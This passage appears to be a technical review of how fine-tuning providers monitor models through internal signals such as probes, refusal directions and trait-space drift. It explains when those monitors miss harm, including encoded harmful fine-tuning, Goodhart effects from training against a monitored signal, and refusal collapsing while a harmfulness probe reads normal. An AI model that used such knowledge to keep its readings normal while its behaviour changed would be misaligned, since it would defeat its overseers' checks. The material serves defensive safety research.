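# Internal safety signals in fine-tuning: how they miss harm, and what happens when training optimises them

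## Fine-tuning, refusal and the signals inside a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job, such as answering a company's support questions. AI companies that sell this as a service are called fine-tuning providers. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains its own model on that data inside its own systems, and the customer then uses the new model over the internet without receiving a copy.

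Commercial chat models have normally gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that refusal, so the provider serving the fine-tuned model needs a way to detect this. It can send the model harmful requests and check the answers. It can also compute numbers from the model's inner workings that should change when the model becomes unsafe. An internal signal is any such number used as evidence about safety. It is far from settled how strongly a normal reading indicates that a model is safe, and this is harder to judge when the provider has trained the model to keep the reading normal.

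### What fine-tuning changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the response the customer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

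Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In this formula, sᵢ is the system prompt of example i (standing instructions given before the conversation), uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the target response, and p is the probability that the model produces it. A response with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7. Training processes the data in small batches, and each batch changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

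The formula has no term for refusal. It covers only the customer's examples, and the model's answers to everything else can shift as a side effect.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each customer ends up with a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. In place of a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

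W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 131,072 between them, or 128 times fewer. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed per task for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, which is a strong reason for anyone with many customers to use the method. The low rank restricts the form of the change to the weights, but does not by itself keep the effect on behaviour small.

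### Refusal can weaken on harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when the customer intends no harm. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. One pass through Alpaca raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

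It was unclear at the time why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training while learning something else, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training on data purely about helpfulness weakens the model's tendency to refuse. In a January 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues wrote that no existing mitigation could guarantee preventing the problem.

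*RefusalGuard* (2026) still finds the effect after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds it in models that take sound as input. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. They used mid-sized open models, so increases of this size may not carry over to a large commercial one.

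Harmful fine-tuning, then, is any fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests, whether or not the customer intends it.

### Activations and the residual stream

To process a prompt, a model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Write x(i, l) for the vector of token i at the start of layer l. Leaving out some details, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give each layer two steps:

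y(i, l) = x(i, l) + Attn(x(1, l), …, x(i, l))

x(i, l+1) = y(i, l) + MLP(y(i, l))

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one token's vector at a time. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so at any depth it is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

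Activations are the values these vectors take on a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt even though the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations afterwards, and most internal signals summarise that difference.

### Probes, the refusal direction and drift

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Given an activation vector h, it computes a score

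z(h) = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying matching entries of w and h and adding up the results. If h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. The probe flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold that its builder has chosen. To fit w and b, the builder collects activations from examples with known labels and adjusts the numbers until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. Real activation vectors have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

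Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already produces. Google runs them in Gemini to catch misuse, drawing on work by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem because it changes the activations that a probe reads.

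A model can carry the information that a request is harmful and still comply with it, so a probe that detects this information does not establish that the model will refuse. Belinkov (2021) reviewed several methodological limits of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

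The refusal direction gets closer to behaviour. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate examples. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. So the direction influences refusal rather than merely accompanying it, at least in the 13 open models they studied.

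To use the refusal direction r as a signal, one can scale it to length one and take its dot product with the activation h, which measures how far h points in that direction. This is a linear probe whose w is computed from two averages. The refusal direction depends on the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests.

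Representation drift needs no labels at all. It is the distance between a model's activations on given inputs and those of the original model on the same inputs. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compute one version by running 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaging the activations at the last token of each prompt, and measuring

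D = ‖h̄(fine-tuned) − h̄(original)‖

If the average moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6), then D = √(3² + 4²) = 5. D measures how far the average moved, not in which direction, so a model that has learned some mathematics and a model that has learned to give dangerous advice could have the same drift. Averaging before measuring the distance can also hide changes. If half the prompts shift one way and half shift equally far the other way, D is zero.

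### Measuring how well a detector works

Suppose a detector scores eight fine-tuned models, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The four harmful models get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The four harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The detection rate is the share of harmful models the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless models it flags. Both rates depend on the score threshold for flagging a model.

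| Flag scores above | Detection rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

(Some papers give the false negative rate instead, which is 100% minus the detection rate.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 16 such pairs. The harmful models' scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all four harmless models' scores, 0.6 is higher than three and 0.3 is higher than two. The harmful model therefore scores higher in 13 pairs, and the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

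A detector with a high AUROC ranks cases well, but its threshold may still work poorly. Nghiem and colleagues built a detector for models that begin to give harmful answers well outside the subject of their fine-tuning, and set its threshold using LoRA runs. On full fine-tuning runs, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at that threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous cases.

Harmful cases may also be rare. If a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 are harmful, a false positive rate of 2% produces about 200 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

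### Why providers look inside

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that someone thinks to include. The 330 instructions of Qi and colleagues cover 11 kinds of misuse in English, and a model could pass all of them and still fail on a kind they leave out. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that safety measures based on behaviour do not reliably catch a model that behaves well only to deceive.

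Monitoring drift also costs less than testing behaviour. To test a model's behaviour, the provider has it write answers and then usually pays for a second model to grade each one. Nghiem and colleagues examined 13 saved versions of the model in each short training run, which would mean 13 rounds of writing and grading per customer. Measuring drift takes a single pass over the prompts, with no answers to write or grade. The saving is reduced because someone must first calibrate the detector on training runs whose harmfulness is already known, which costs more than the monitoring itself. Nghiem and colleagues therefore propose using their detector to decide when to run behavioural tests, not to replace them.

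Coverage is also a partial problem for internal signals, because someone has to choose the prompts on which the provider computes them. The hope is that a change in how the model treats harmful requests also changes its activations on other, ordinary prompts. This is an empirical claim that may hold for some kinds of fine-tuning and fail for others.

### When a harmful model gives normal readings

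Sometimes a monitor, meaning an internal signal that the provider reads but does not use in training, misses harm because it measures the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, the internal signs of refusal still built up through the middle and late layers, but the signs of compliance grew stronger and outweighed them. A monitor that tracked only the signs of refusal could give normal readings for a model that had stopped refusing. This failure involves no deception, and tracking a different signal or layer may be enough to catch it.

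A customer may also disguise the harm through encoded harmful fine-tuning, in which neither the training data nor the model's answers to ordinary tests show the harmful content. Because such a customer may adapt to the provider's checks, a good record on accidental cases is weak evidence that the checks will catch disguised harm. Nghiem and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberately hidden behaviour from what their results guarantee.

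The provider can also weaken a monitor itself, even when no customer is hostile. If it notices that drift or a probe score tends to go with harm, it may add a training constraint, which is a penalty, reward or restriction that keeps the signal within bounds during training. This might preserve safety, or it might teach the model to keep the signal steady while its behaviour changes in ways the signal does not detect. The risk is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A normal reading no longer separates the two outcomes, because training would have produced it either way. To tell them apart, the provider needs a held-out measure, which is a test of safety that had no influence on training.

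## What internal signals reveal when training does not target them

A monitor is most likely to work when the provider only reads it and nobody is trying to evade it. Nghiem and colleagues measured how well a monitor works under those conditions. They looked for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. It is hard to detect from the ordinary statistics of a training run, because the model's error on the customer's examples falls whether or not those examples are harmful.

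### How trait-space monitoring works

Trait-space monitoring adds the direction of the movement, which the drift distance D leaves out. Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits related to safety: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they computed a direction in the model's activations before any fine-tuning.

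Take harmlessness. They wrote five system prompts that tell the model to be safe and five that tell it to disregard safety, and paired each one with the same 30 everyday questions. This gives 150 activations of each kind, which they read at the last token of the prompt in one intermediate layer. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

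The method is similar to the one for finding the refusal direction, but it uses opposite instructions instead of harmful and harmless requests. To choose the layer, the researchers added the directions to the activations at several layers and looked for one where this strongly changed the model's answers but left them coherent.

Every 10 training steps they save a version of the model, called a checkpoint, run the 115 neutral prompts through it and average the activations. They then project the average onto each trait direction and subtract the original model's value:

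s(k) = h̄(k) · d

Δs(k) = s(k) − s(0)

Here k is the checkpoint and 0 is the original model. Suppose the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6), so that D = 5. Along one trait's direction, (0.6, 0.8), s rises from 2.2 to 7.2, a change of 5. Along another trait's direction, (0.8, −0.6), s stays at −0.4 even though the average activation has moved.

The seven changes are the inputs to a regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number, here the rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each language model, using training runs for which they had already measured the true rate. To measure it, they had the model answer 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. They excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text, and counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous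 if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, or at least five if none of the 72 were excluded. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

### Results on new datasets

The main experiment used LoRA to fine-tune four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The four calibration datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some compliant answers to harmful requests. The three test datasets contained risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences turned out not to misalign these models. Using three random seeds for each model and test dataset gave 36 test runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

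The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. All five false alarms came from runs that became dangerous later on. Simpler signals did much worse on the same checkpoints:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
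| Seven traits, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Drift distance D | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many small decision trees. The calibration data did not clearly favour the forest, so a provider could easily have picked gradient boosting and had nearly six times as many false alarms.

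The monitor gives little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. A prompt alarm can still be useful, because much of the task may be learned before misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the task learning came before emergent misalignment. A provider that went back to the last checkpoint before the alarm might therefore lose little of that learning.

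Every dangerous test run involved harmful advice, and so did one of the calibration datasets, so the monitor was not being tested on a new kind of harm. Nghiem and colleagues therefore removed all harmful advice from calibration and added a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which had almost no dangerous checkpoints left in calibration. The monitor can evidently detect a kind of harm that was absent from calibration, but only if calibration included another kind that made the same model dangerous.

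### Why one drift number is not enough

The seven trait readings tend to move together. A single weighted combination of them accounts for 78.6% of the variation among the calibration runs, and movement along it mostly means less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. A simpler alarm that tracks only this combination misses 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

Two of the Llama models each moved about 0.49 along the main axis. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, below the danger line, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. An alarm that uses only movement along this axis has to flag both models or neither. Their seven-trait profiles differ, which gives the regressor information it can use to distinguish them.

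Tracking more numbers does not by itself improve detection, though. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the traits with seven unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. When they instead removed the original traits one at a time until only honesty was left, it missed 2.8%. A monitor can therefore detect most of the dangerous checkpoints in these tests with a single number, if that number measures movement in a useful direction.

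Nghiem and colleagues treat the seven traits as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate tests of each trait. A change in the honesty coordinate therefore does not by itself show that a model has become less honest. The traits that mattered most also differed between models (harmlessness for Llama, honesty for Mistral, helpfulness for Qwen).

### Harmless training also moves the model

Most customers of a fine-tuning service presumably upload harmless data, so a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how it reacts to such data. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious counterpart to each reckless story in the extreme-sports dataset, using the same prompts. They then trained the same models separately on each version.

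The safe stories also moved the activations, 72% as far as the reckless stories did on Llama and 65% as far on Qwen. Yet the safe stories produced misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the reckless ones. The seven-trait monitor mostly distinguished the two, with 0.9% false alarms and 6.2% misses. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints, all four close to the 6% threshold. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports harmless training that moved activations further than harmful training did, although a training constraint limited the drift in the harmful run.

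Long training runs are harder to monitor. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, even though the misalignment rate stayed below 6%. They then added a long harmless run to the calibration data and gave the detector two more inputs, the step number and the average movement per step. This eliminated false alarms on three models and reduced them to 2.8% on Gemma, and the detector still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice. The seven-trait version did not benefit in the same way. With the step number added, a simple classifier on the seven traits flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints.

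Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca made models comply with more harmful requests, which the 72 questions do not measure. Carefully selecting harmless data does not remove the danger either. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 harmless examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety training, and the resulting models still answered more than 52% of harmful requests unsafely.

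Drift can also be well under way before the damage shows. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly and measured how far its weights, not its activations, moved towards a danger direction, the weight change that results from training on harmful examples. Most of the movement came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, as the movement slowed. A provider that dismissed the early drift as harmless would have been wrong in that case.

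Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on the definition of harm behind the labels. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets, and argues that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. Nghiem and colleagues checked for some of these effects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers, it put all 36 final test models on the same side of the danger line as GPT-4o had. A separate score from 140 other prompts matched the monitor on 96.4% of checkpoints. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge, but the checks did not cover the long Alpaca runs, where the definition of harm matters most.

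### When a monitor needs recalibrating

Drift along the main axis builds up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within 10 with full fine-tuning. After that, its size is a poor guide to how misaligned the model has become. This is probably much of the reason the monitor, which was calibrated on LoRA runs, missed roughly 22% of dangerous checkpoints in full fine-tuning runs. A lower threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues could find it only by using the true labels for those runs.

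A random forest fitted on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but missed all 55 on the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. After recalibration on Qwen's own runs, it still missed 16.4%. Even rewording the system prompts used to derive the trait directions raised the miss rate on the original test from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the AUROC hardly changed. In most of these cases, the classifier still ranked checkpoints well but its threshold no longer worked.

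The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It never went off, and recalibrating it did not produce a good balance between misses and false alarms. This failure could affect customers who fine-tune a model in several rounds.

### Persona vectors as monitors

Chen and colleagues proposed a closely related signal, the persona vector, in 2025. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers compute it by prompting a model to produce responses that express a trait and responses that do not, averaging the activations over the tokens of each response, and subtracting one group's average from the other's. A persona vector therefore uses activations from the response itself, whereas Nghiem and colleagues read the activations just before the model starts writing.

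For comparison, they rebuilt the persona vector for "evil" in each of their four models from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses. It missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of safe ones. Other regressors lowered the false alarm rate to 8.4% but missed around 15% of dangerous checkpoints. This comparison used one persona vector against seven traits, so it doesn't show how well a set of several persona vectors would do.

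Both methods compute their directions once and keep using them as the model changes. There is some support for this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), where vectors from early in a model's original training could still steer the finished chat model. But steering means adding a direction and watching the behaviour change. It does not establish that a reading along the same direction predicts behaviour after a customer's fine-tuning. (The refusal direction raises the same question.)

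In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched for a signal of misalignment by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It sometimes revealed misalignment before their behavioural tests did. They chose it from 2.1 million features partly because it became more active in misaligned models, so its success in distinguishing those same models from the others is weaker evidence than success on new models would be.

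*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Neither the similarity between LoRA weight changes nor the size of the training updates changed reliably when behaviour did. Nghiem and colleagues also got poor results from the size of the weight change, so both papers may count against using size as a signal. A more serious problem is that emergent misalignment itself was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a monitor that works on three test datasets could do noticeably worse on a fourth.

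### Drift under different training methods

Nghiem and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in all their runs. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when an automatic check finds them correct. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming, and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking.

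Supervised fine-tuning moved the alignment scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5. Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty fell in between. Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 of 60 combinations of model and measure improved and 30 got worse, so an overall average could look steady while refusal declined.

For seven concepts they also measured how clearly the activations separate examples of a behaviour from examples of its opposite. The signal is the distance between the two group averages after training, divided by the distance before:

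ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖(fine-tuned) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖(original)

If the distance shrinks from 10 to 8, the ratio is 0.8. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning left the ratios close to 1.

The ratios followed behaviour quite closely. The correlation, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, ranged in size from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Its sign varied between concepts and was positive for refusal (+0.81) but negative for power-seeking (−0.95). Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that some test scores run the opposite way. A provider would therefore have to learn the sign for each concept from labelled runs before it could tell whether a falling ratio was bad news.

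Overall distance from the original model was less informative. It kept growing during supervised fine-tuning even when some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse and then partly recovered, so a monitor based on distance would have shown steady deterioration.

Elcock and colleagues are also more pessimistic about stopping early than *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, because they found that a model can already have drifted substantially by the time it has learned its task. The two results are compatible, since Elcock and colleagues looked for any sizeable shift on 15 measures, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* looked for the onset of broadly harmful answers. Elcock and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they report correlations, not how many harmful models an alarm would catch.

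### When activations and answers disagree

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence most directly. Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and separately tested the models' behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and then asked 180 questions about whether the model would turn down extra resources or influence.

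On Llama the power-seeking reading and the behaviour both moved as the harmful share grew, though not at the same pace. At 75% harmful data, the reading had covered 94% of its full shift, and good answers had fallen by 19 of an eventual 31 percentage points. The results for Qwen depended on whether it was allowed to reason:

| Harmful share of data | Power-seeking reading, share of full shift | Fall in good answers, reasoning off | Fall in good answers, reasoning on |
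| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

The internal reading at 75% reflected a real change in the model that running it with reasoning on, a common setting, happened to suppress. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far worse answers. A provider that tested only with reasoning on would have seen nothing wrong and might have dismissed the internal reading as a false alarm. Kaplan found no sign that the model was reaching a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then hiding it, as its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

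Internal readings can also shift without a matching change in behaviour. When Kaplan trained Qwen only on correct medical advice, its power-seeking reading shifted about twice as much as the additional shift caused by harmful answers, yet the model became no more inclined to seek power. On some traits, two runs on the same harmful data with different random seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift. Kaplan's remedy is to compare each fine-tuned model with a second one trained on a matched, harmless version of the data. That works in an experiment, but a provider would have to train twice and would need a harmless version of the customer's dataset, which it will seldom have.

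Training on the correct advice also did some harm. With reasoning off, it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points in Qwen and 19 in Llama, in a small test of 35 requests that Kaplan treats as exploratory. The large change in the power-seeking reading may partly reflect this drop in refusals, or only a new habit of answering like a doctor.

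## How refusal can disappear while a harmfulness probe looks normal

A safety-trained model usually refuses requests that it internally represents as harmful, so a harmfulness probe can be mistaken for a measure of safety. Harmful fine-tuning can remove the refusals but leave that representation in place, even when the customer's data is openly harmful and the provider has put no penalty on the probe. The probe then still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the model refuses neither.

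### Recognising harm and refusing it

A chat prompt ends with a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it accepted. For requests the model handled wrongly, they then checked which average the activations were closer to.

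At the end of the instruction, harmful requests lay closer to the harmful group even when the model accepted them, and harmless requests to the harmless group even when it refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them.

This is not conclusive, because the model may have misjudged the requests it got wrong, and the activations at the end of the prompt could also reflect harmfulness, only mistakenly. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and added each to the model's activations. Either one made models refuse harmless requests, so their effect on refusal did not distinguish them. But the directions are quite different. On Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular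 ones.

To separate their effects, the researchers changed what a refusal word would mean. They put the request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request in the question | Direction added | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a cake | None | No |
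| Make a cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | No |

If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have favoured "Certainly". It favoured "No" for both requests, so it seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question is. The test shows that the two directions affect behaviour differently, which the clustering could not show. It is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same under refusal steering, because a push towards "No" would hide any change in that assessment.

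Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and found that this barely changed the harmfulness signal. In a post on the work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they add that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest this may be why fine-tuning on one kind of harm can weaken safety in many others.

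*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some behavioural support for the idea of a shared refusal mechanism, although it does not test the mechanism directly. They fine-tuned a coding model separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one general. The general set did the most damage on all three tests of malicious coding requests. After training on it, the model complied with 98.5% of the requests in one test.

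### What safety training adds

What models can do before safety training helps explain this separation. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no chat or safety training, with their chat versions. They measured how well a probe could read harmfulness from the output of each attention and MLP step, and how much each step pushed the model towards refusing.

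For the second measurement they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities partway through the network, as if the model stopped there. Their refusal score amounts to

E = log [P(refusal words) / P(compliance words)]

If refusal words and compliance words each have a probability of 0.2, E is 0. If refusal words have 0.8 and compliance words 0.1, E is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A step that moves the model from the first state to the second raises E by 2.1, towards refusal. Weng and colleagues tested whether a step responds to harm in particular by subtracting its average effect on harmless prompts from its average effect on harmful ones.

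Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it more readable. But the MLP steps' combined push towards refusing harmful requests grew in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, and it shifted to later layers. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive part of that push in the base models and 64% in the chat models.

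So safety training seems mostly to link refusal to a distinction the model could already make. This would help explain why fine-tuning can break that link and leave the distinction intact, though Weng and colleagues did not run harmful fine-tuning. One possible remedy is to strengthen the link. The training method in *HARC* (2026) couples the harmfulness and refusal directions and aims to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusal.

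### A frozen probe after harmful fine-tuning

A frozen probe keeps the weights and threshold from its original fitting while the model changes. This is the cheapest option for a provider, which can fit one probe on its own model and apply it to every customer's version. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested what happens to such a probe when refusal collapses.

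LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples per model nearly eliminated refusal in six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models refused 91% to 100% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards, when a separate safety classifier rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe. Freezing the layers that seemed to matter most for refusal did not restore it with this amount of fine-tuning.

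Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each of four depths in the original model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and then applied each probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Six models, four depths and three training runs give 72 combinations.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. In 67 of the 72 combinations, it beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, whose best score was 0.846. In most cases, a provider tracking AUROC would have thought the probe was working well, even though the model had almost entirely stopped refusing.

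The original threshold did much worse, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 95% and at 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 combinations. Half of the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

### How the threshold fails while the ranking survives

Suppose three harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and three harmless ones score −1, 0 and 1. A threshold of 2 separates them perfectly. Now let fine-tuning lower every score by 4, or raise every score by 4:

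| | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
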